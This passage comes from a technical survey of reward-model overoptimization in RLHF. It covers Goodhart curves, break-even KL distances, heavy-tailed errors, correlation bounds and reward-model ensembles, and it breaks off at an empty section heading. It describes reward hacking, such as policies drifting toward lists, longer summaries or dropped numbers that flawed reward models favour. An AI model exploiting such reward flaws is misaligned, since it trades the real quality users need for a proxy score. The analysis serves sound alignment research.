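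Lang and colleagues prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, and training on apparent value leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of the two failures. This is because apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected policy has more apparent value and less true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

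The proof compares the result with the best possible policy, so it shows that the result falls short of that policy. Whether training also does net harm depends on the starting model. In the first case, the true value of an agent that initially installed only the drivers would rise from 1 to 3, but that of an agent that already tried CUDA and reported errors would drop from 3.5 to 3. In the second case, an agent that initially stopped after the drivers would fall from 1 to −2.5.

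A developer who knows what the rater sees and believes can account for it in training. In experiments with simulated raters, doing so produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary preference training had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so the ratings couldn't show how much the user valued each outcome.

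### Errors that depend on the comparison

Structured errors in preference data are not always worse than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots using a programmed teacher's comparisons of pairs of movements. They made the teacher err on particular kinds of pairs and compared the results with those from random errors at the same rate. The table shows final returns (higher is better), averaged over five runs, when the teacher got 30% of comparisons wrong.

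| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of these two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

All three kinds of structured error did more damage than random error in HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but none did in Walker. The standard deviations ranged from 83 to 228, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

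These runs used RIME, a training method that filters out preference labels to which its reward model assigns a low probability. This works for random errors, many of which are on pairs with an obvious winner. But when the reward model scores both options in a pair almost equally, a wrong label doesn't get a low probability, so the filter tends to keep it. In 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, RIME was not the best of the four methods tested, although it was the only one designed to handle noise.

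Errors concentrated on close pairs can also be less harmful, because confusing two similar movements matters little if they are about equally good. Li and colleagues found an extreme example in a pole-balancing task with a small vision-language model as the teacher. The model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, mostly on nearly identical images, and the trained policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were random at the same rate.

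The paper gives no scores for untrained policies, so its results show which errors reduced performance more, but not whether any of the training runs did net harm.

### Finding and removing bad labels

Auditors of preference data have to judge human labels without knowing the right answers. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) used eight highly rated reward models to check the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset. On 7.1% of the comparisons, all eight models disagreed with the human label, and on another 18.7%, at least five did. Because the models may share errors, Yeh and colleagues also had three people re-examine 160 of the comparisons and explain their choices.

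When all eight reward models and most of the new annotators contradicted a label, the cause was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. More raters would correct most of these mistakes. When the new annotators disagreed with one another, plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases. They usually disagreed because they set different thresholds for a good reply (37%), applied different criteria (29%) or were judging a matter of taste (28%). In other pairs both replies were bad, often because both were harmful or both contained false or irrelevant information. Adding raters cannot fix this problem, because choosing between two harmful replies doesn't show how to write a harmless one.

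Yeh and colleagues then designed an automatic cleaning method around these causes. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data, though ties could account for part of that figure. The method also did better than ten other ways of cleaning. These results show that training on the original labels worked less well than training on the cleaned ones, but they don't show that the original labels made the model worse than it was before training.

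Inaccurate reward models can be a problem as well as poor labels. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, cleaned the same dataset with GPT-4 and tested reward models that earlier studies had used. Some did little better than guessing, and one, Beaver-7B, picked the better reply only 25.4% of the time on a set of helpfulness comparisons. If it ranked a model's own replies equally badly, training the model on those rankings should lower helpfulness from the start. Liu and colleagues trained a model with Beaver-7B and got lower scores than with three more accurate reward models. The reported comparison doesn't include the model's score before training, so it can't confirm net harm, though net harm is plausible.

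The audits give some support to the view that human preferences are still a useful training signal overall, despite these flaws. After training on the HH comparisons, Revel's reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Some of the remaining disagreements may be due to faulty labels, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got "wrong" both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. In Shapira's tests, where every question contained a mistaken belief, the reward models favored correcting the user on most questions. OpenAI also still considers thumbs-down ratings useful, because they usually mean that something went wrong.

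A biased human signal can improve a model on most measures and still make it worse on a few, such as sycophancy. Evidence of overall improvement is weakest when the measures depend on human approval. Approval rose by at least six points in all three of Wen's experiments, so a developer who looked only at approval would have counted all three as successes.

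## How much optimization a flawed signal can bear

A slight bias toward comforting replies in the training signal has little effect under a strong KL penalty but dominates the model's behavior under a weak one. Researchers have measured how true value changes as optimization gets stronger, and these measurements can be used to estimate when training leaves a model worse than it started.

### Measured curves

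The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage of optimization would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold score, as the true value. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always labeled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, and then optimized a language model against one of these at a time.

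The gold score rose at first and later fell. They set the starting model's gold score to zero, so a negative score means net harm by the gold model's standard. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly it erodes, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas empirically, by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong near the start. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

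Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline mostly on replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. Length might correlate with quality among ordinary replies, for example, but not among extremely long ones.

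### Where the gain is gone

The formulas also give the break-even point, where further optimization has erased the whole gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks where the slope $a - 2bd$ is zero, at $d = a/2b$, and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. The break-even point is therefore twice as far from the starting model as the peak, at four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where the slope $a - b\log d - b$ is zero, at $\log d = a/b - 1$, and returns to zero at $\log d = a/b$. The break-even point is therefore $e$ times as far from the starting model as the peak, at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the KL divergence.

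Neither ratio depends on $a$ or $b$, so a developer who knows where the peak is can estimate the break-even point. For best-of-n, the break-even point is usually very far away.

| Peak at n | KL at peak | KL at break-even | Break-even at n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 4,200 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 890,000 |

If these curves hold, best-of-n does net harm only when the reward model is so poor that the peak comes after a few candidates, or when someone samples an extremely large number of them.

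Reinforcement learning loses the gain much sooner, even though its ratio is larger. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaks after 1,000 steps, the gain is gone after about 2,700. Training for three times the best length is an easy mistake when the only visible score keeps rising. The chatbot that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty ended up far below its starting score.

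KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning produces much more of it for the same change in score, partly because a model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor true value.

A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels. With a single reward model, removing the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered performance considerably.

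All of these curves compare a small reward model with a bigger one. If both share a fault, such as scoring confident wrong answers too highly, the gold score will not drop when training exploits that fault. The true break-even point could then come earlier than the gold score suggests.

### More data and fresh data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their model, the true values of the possible replies are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $p$ of the replies is relevant to any one prompt, and the developer allows a KL divergence of at most $K$. The gain then can't exceed

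$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this ceiling. More data extends the useful range very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the useful KL divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 and the ceiling on the gain by 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, explaining 99.0% of the variance compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root specifically.

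The ceiling levels off but never falls because Aouad and colleagues reach the predicted rate with a reward model that scores each reply at its expected true value, given the comparisons. With such a model, the average score of any policy equals its average true value, so optimizing the score cannot do harm on average, as in Good's theorem. If the data contain no information about a reply, this model gives it an average score, whereas a trained network extrapolates and may give it a very high one. The decline in Gao's curves is a sign that real reward models don't score replies this way.

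Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gain. The break-even distance would be $k$ times as large. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around the current model as the first was around the original.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Models carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original model was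 more robust but left less room for improvement.

The same rise and fall appears in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods that fit a model directly to comparisons, when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold standard. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing from more candidates increasingly favors actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic. Choosing among 75 candidates with some randomness, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly.

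*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true value changes direction at most once as best-of-n or a similar method gets stronger. True value may rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Under those conditions, a developer who sees true value start to fall after a rise has no reason to expect a recovery from strengthening the method further.

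### Heavy-tailed error

When error is independent of true value, ideal training raises true value throughout, as long as the average of $e^{sX}$ is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which this average is infinite. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. Errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed, but normal errors are not.

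Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. With heavy-tailed error, there are models with an enormous proxy reward that have hardly moved from the starting model. To construct one, take the outputs that score above a high threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. They then add at least $c$ to the average score, at a KL cost of roughly

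$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

The table shows this cost for $c = 10$, when the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ and when it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, one output in 100,000 has a score above a million. The other 99,999 are as good as before, so average true value is almost unchanged. Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart therefore produces no gain rather than net harm. It would cause net harm only if true value had a heavy lower tail, so that the rare outputs were bad enough to pull down the average by themselves.

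The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. They get a similar result for a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because huge scores then almost always come from huge errors.

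### When error depends on true value

The results that promise a gain need the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the outputs that pass it come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so true value stops rising. (They put the limit at 0, but it works out at 1, since the best outputs in the group need the least luck.)

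Optimizing a flawed signal can do net harm when the noise is concentrated in worse outputs. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 only when the true value is between −2 and −1.

| Score threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.05% | −0.97 |

This error is random by the definition used here because it depends only on true value. It is also light-tailed and averages zero. Mild selection still helps a great deal, but strict selection leaves mostly bad outputs that scored high by chance. A reward model would behave like this if it scored sensible replies accurately and garbled ones erratically.

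Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. The smaller model's scores for random text were roughly normal. The larger model's scores were ambiguous for random text but roughly normal for replies written by a Llama chat model. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Outputting the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026. The KL divergence would be 13, which is enough for best-of-n with more than a million candidates.

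These tests suggest that the error is light-tailed, though a better search might find more extreme outliers. If the error in Gao's reward models was also light-tailed, true value could not have declined unless the error depended on it. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that it did, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward also make a reply worse.

### A guarantee from correlation

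The penalty that prevented net harm in Laidlaw's five environments comes from a bound that requires only the correlation $r$ between proxy reward and true value under the starting model. The bound holds however the errors arise, without requiring independence.

Let $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$ be the two quantities after subtracting their averages under the starting model and dividing by their standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy into a part that follows true value and a remainder:

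$$\tilde U = r\,\tilde V + W$$

Under the starting model, $W$ averages zero, has variance $1 - r^2$ and is uncorrelated with true value. The danger is that training raises $\tilde U$ only by raising $W$. How much it can do so depends on how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved, which the bound measures by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

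The average of $W$ under $\pi$ is the sum of $\pi_0(y)\,W(y)\,(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y) - 1)$ over all outputs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Substituting it into the split gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde V] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right side is positive, training has improved the model. A second bound comes from splitting true value into $r\tilde U$ and a remainder. Raising the average score by $m$ accounts for $m^2$ of the chi-squared divergence, so the remainder can lower true value by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - m^2)}$. This bound, $r\,m$ minus that square root, becomes positive at the same point as the first and is somewhat tighter elsewhere.

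Best-of-n is a convenient test case because its chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$ when no two outputs have the same score. Suppose scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true value. The table gives all changes in standard deviations, and its last column assumes the benign case where scores and true value are jointly normal.

| n | Rise in score | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed change in true value | Change if jointly normal |
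|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | +0.44 | +0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | +0.19 | +1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −1.26 | +1.87 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee holds only up to about n = 21. Beyond that, the model may still be improving, but the correlation no longer proves it. Ruling out net harm would take a correlation of 0.91 at n = 64 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. The effect of strong optimization depends almost entirely on rare outputs, which hardly affect the correlation.

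Chi-squared divergence is also large in the heavy-tailed construction, where KL divergence stays small. The model that puts 1% of its outputs above a threshold of 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergence, a family that includes a version of chi-squared, showing that a limit on it prevents proxy reward from growing without bound under certain heavy tails.

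For tasks with many steps, it also matters whether the divergence compares the policies' choices or the states they reach. In the insulin simulation, a policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every moment and still drift into dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing the difference in choices failed to beat the base policy, whereas penalizing the difference in states produced a clear gain. For the chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent, and penalizing KL divergence did only slightly worse than penalizing chi-squared divergence.

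To use the bound, a developer has to estimate $r$, which requires some outputs whose true value is known. The bound may also never become positive, even when a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where this happens, and a developer who relied on the bound in those cases would keep the starting model.

### Low average error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove that a low average error often guarantees nothing about a policy trained with that reward model. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\varepsilon$ on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below $L$. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

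A data distribution is unsafe if the outputs of some bad policy have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in it. A reward model can then give those outputs the highest score and be correct everywhere else. Its average error is below $\varepsilon$ because it is wrong so rarely, but the bad policy maximizes its reward. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no outputs in common, the outputs of at least one must be rare in any distribution, so no distribution is safe.

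Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could answer in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and no dataset covers them all. A reward model can wrongly approve answers in one of these styles without a visible increase in its error.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, because the score advantage a reply needs to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the reply's rarity. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reply with a starting probability of one in a billion will make up half the outputs of the model that maximizes the penalized reward if it outscores the other replies by 2.1 points. If the reward model gives it that lead by mistake, the mistake adds only about 0.000000002 to the reward model's average error on the starting model's replies.

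If the data give every output some probability, a small enough error ensures low regret, and with a penalty it can also ensure that the trained model beats the reference model. But the error may have to be smaller than the probability of the rarest output, which is unachievable for a language model.

Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training is unlikely to produce that model, and deep learning usually does better than its worst case. They leave open how far such cases explain failures in practice. Still, the theorem shows that a reward model's low test error doesn't rule out net harm, because the test may not have sampled the outputs that matter.

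### Omitted goods that compete for resources

A signal can also be flawed because it leaves something out, even if it is accurate about what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes, a limit on how much of them can exist at once, and a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes.

In their example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being.

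| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises while the system trades plentiful goods for scarce ones and falls once the trade reverses. Gaining the last 1% of proxy reward lowers true value by 1.9 points, to below its starting level. If the system started with 5 of every good, true value would fall from the first step. In Baker's incentive model, too strong an incentive does harm through the cost of effort, whereas here true value itself falls.

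Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Whether this does net harm depends on how low that minimum is. If each attribute has diminishing returns and an omitted one can fall far enough, true value ends up below any given level. This holds for any choice of proxy attributes and any optimization method.

For a language model, the limited resource might be the length of a reply. If raters reward warmth and clarity but don't notice missing warnings, warm language may replace the warnings. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns optimization that continues until the proxy can't rise any further, and developers normally stop long before that.

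The paper also describes two ways to avoid this problem. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. Otherwise, the designer can keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, which resembles retraining a reward model between rounds. Each short stretch of optimization then raises true value, provided the system moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If the proxy can cover only $J$ attributes, this guarantee ends once the $J + 1$ most important ones matter equally, because any proxy must then omit an attribute that matters as much as those it rewards.

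## What combining several reward models removes and what it leaves

Developers can limit how hard they optimize a flawed score, but they can also try to improve the score by training several reward models and combining them into an ensemble. If one model scores an output too highly, the others may not. An ensemble also tests where the error comes from, because combining scores can cancel errors specific to individual models but not errors they all share.

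### How much averaging removes

Suppose M reward models score the same reply. (Many papers write the number of models as J, which here stands for Youden's J.) Model $i$ gives the score $V + X_i$, every error $X_i$ has variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is the sum of M variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{(M-1)\,r}{M}\right)$$

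Independent errors would give $s^2/M$, so the ensemble is worth as much as

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r}$$

independent models. As M grows, this effective number approaches $1/r$ and stops there.

The last column below shows the earlier example of a developer who picks the best of 16 replies using a reward model whose scores have an error with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the chosen reply is worth 0.56 with one such model and 1.77 with a perfect one.

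| Correlation of errors | Error variance, ten models | Effective number | Limit with endless models | Value of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 s² | 10 | None | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 s² | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 s² | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.61 |

At a correlation of 0.8, ten models do barely better than one, and a thousand would hardly improve on ten.

### Rules for combining scores

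The simplest rule is to average the models' scores, but one model's large mistake can still give a bad reply the highest average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score any model gives. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean, such as half the variance of the scores. The table applies these rules to three replies scored by five models.

| Reply | True value | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
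|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Fools one model | 0.5 | 9.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −3.58 |
| Fools all five | −1 | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the second reply above the good one, and the two conservative rules correct this. But all three rules rank the worst reply first.

Worst-case scoring also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so two models can agree about every comparison while their scores still differ by a constant on each prompt. The lowest score would then come from the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

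### Ensembles that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels. They trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data. These models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the examples. The team ran the test with clean labels and with some labels flipped to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

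In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The mean overoptimized only on noisy labels. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single model's on clean labels and 75% higher on noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with proximal policy optimization. The conservative rules reduced the decline in gold score but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized their mean score, but only about 20% under the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean had therefore moved the policy toward replies that some of the models scored too highly, an error that an ensemble can expose.

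A design that uses less compute may work as well. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. In a similar test with a gold model, this worked about as well as three complete reward models. Fine-tuning complete copies of one pretrained model may therefore add little useful variety beyond that of separate final layers.

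### Members that differ from pretraining onward

Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward models that differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned five separate reward models from each. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, all about equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

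The reward models were similarly accurate but often disagreed about which summary was best. When the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, each picked the best of 16 summaries of Reddit posts, two models from the same pretraining run made the same choice 57% of the time, and two from different runs did so 40% of the time. When a model picked from 64 candidates, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 points above. Models from the same run therefore revealed only about half of the exaggeration that models from other runs did.

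In best-of-64 selection, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90.0% with one whose members differed from pretraining onward.

Reinforcement learning came closer to net harm with the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. The table gives the larger model's scores after training, with ensembles averaging their members' outputs.

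| KL penalty | Single model | Varied in fine-tuning | Varied from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

A penalty of 0.5 keeps the model close to its starting point, so the score in the first row is roughly the starting score, though the true starting score may be lower. By that standard, training with the weakest penalty did net harm with the single reward model and probably with the first kind of ensemble. With the ensemble whose members differed from pretraining onward, the score lost much of its gain but stayed above the first row. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, no score collapsed at the weakest penalty, and both kinds of ensemble scored about 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

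These scores may be too favorable, since the larger model was trained on the same comparisons and could share the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, showed more cases where further optimization made the outputs worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that persisted even with ensembles whose models differed from pretraining onward. An assistant trained to be helpful began writing about half its replies as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the human-preferred replies and the rejected ones. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

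The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near their training examples, but training a model against an ensemble can push it toward outputs where every member extrapolates in the same way.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this failure mathematically. In the simplest version of their analysis, each error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, $X_i = C + I_i$, and all the parts are independent. Let D be the variance of the M scores for one reply. Then

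$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \mathrm{Var}(C) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(I)$$

The shared part $C$ drops out of the disagreement because it moves every score by the same amount. Suppose two ensembles each have ten models whose individual errors have variance 1, and only the second has a shared error, with variance 4. Both show an average disagreement of 0.9, but the error variance of the mean is 0.1 in the first and 4.1 in the second. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the average is reliable, and the average can be bad even when the models agree closely.

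No cleverer statistic would help. Take any function $h$ of the reply that averages zero, and imagine a second world in which true value is $V + h$ and every model's error is $X_i - h$. The scores are the same in both worlds:

$$(V + h) + (X_i - h) = V + X_i$$

Anything a developer computes from the scores alone must also be the same in both worlds, even though the shared error differs between them. Everitt and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds in their argument about corrupted rewards.

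If $V$ is the true value in the first world, measured from its average, and $h = -2V$, then the true value in the second world is $-V$. Every reply that was better than average in the first world is equally far below average in the second. If a small step toward the ensemble's score helps in the first world, it hurts in the second. The models' scores therefore cannot rule out net harm, however many models there are or however well they agree.

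To separate the models' shared error from true quality, a developer needs an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. But anchors have errors too. If a developer estimates each model's error by subtracting a noisy anchor from its score, the same noise enters every estimate and looks like shared error. For example, if four models each have error variance $s^2 = 1$ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average error has variance 0.625. Measured against an anchor with independent noise of variance 1, that variance would appear to be 1.625.

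Two anchors with independent errors solve this. The developer estimates the ensemble's error once with each anchor and takes the covariance of the two estimates. The anchors' noise cancels on average, leaving 0.625. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, this method came within 0.002 of the correct value.

Independence is much harder to get in practice. Two reward models from different families, used as anchors, gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer can check maths answers exactly, but reward models are most needed for open-ended replies, where two learned anchors may not even measure the same thing.

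Their test on real reward models modestly supports averaging. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem, about 3% of them right, and five reward models scored them. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a right answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. That difference could be chance, but the five together beat the average single model by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores clearly beat the mean. Perfect selection would have found a right answer to about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble still failed on most of the problems that had a right answer among the 32.

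### When averaging makes harm worse

The covariance condition shows what an ensemble can change. Averaging the scores averages their covariances with true value:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar U, V) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, V)$$

If only one model has a badly misleading error, averaging it with the others can offset that error. Suppose $\mathrm{Var}(V) = 1$ and one model's error has a covariance of −3 with true value. That model's reward then has a covariance of 1 − 3 = −2 with true value, so using it alone does harm. Averaging it with four models whose errors are unrelated to true value raises the covariance to 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so a small step toward higher average reward helps.

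If every reward model has the same covariance with true value, averaging their scores leaves that covariance unchanged but removes individual noise, which had limited the damage by making selection more random. Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation 2, a covariance of −1.2 with true value and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. Picking the best of 16 replies by one model's score then lowers true value by 0.22 on average, while picking by the mean of ten models lowers it by 0.39. Ideal training at a fixed KL penalty would do equal harm with either score, but training on the ensemble's score would change the model less.

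### Panels of language-model judges

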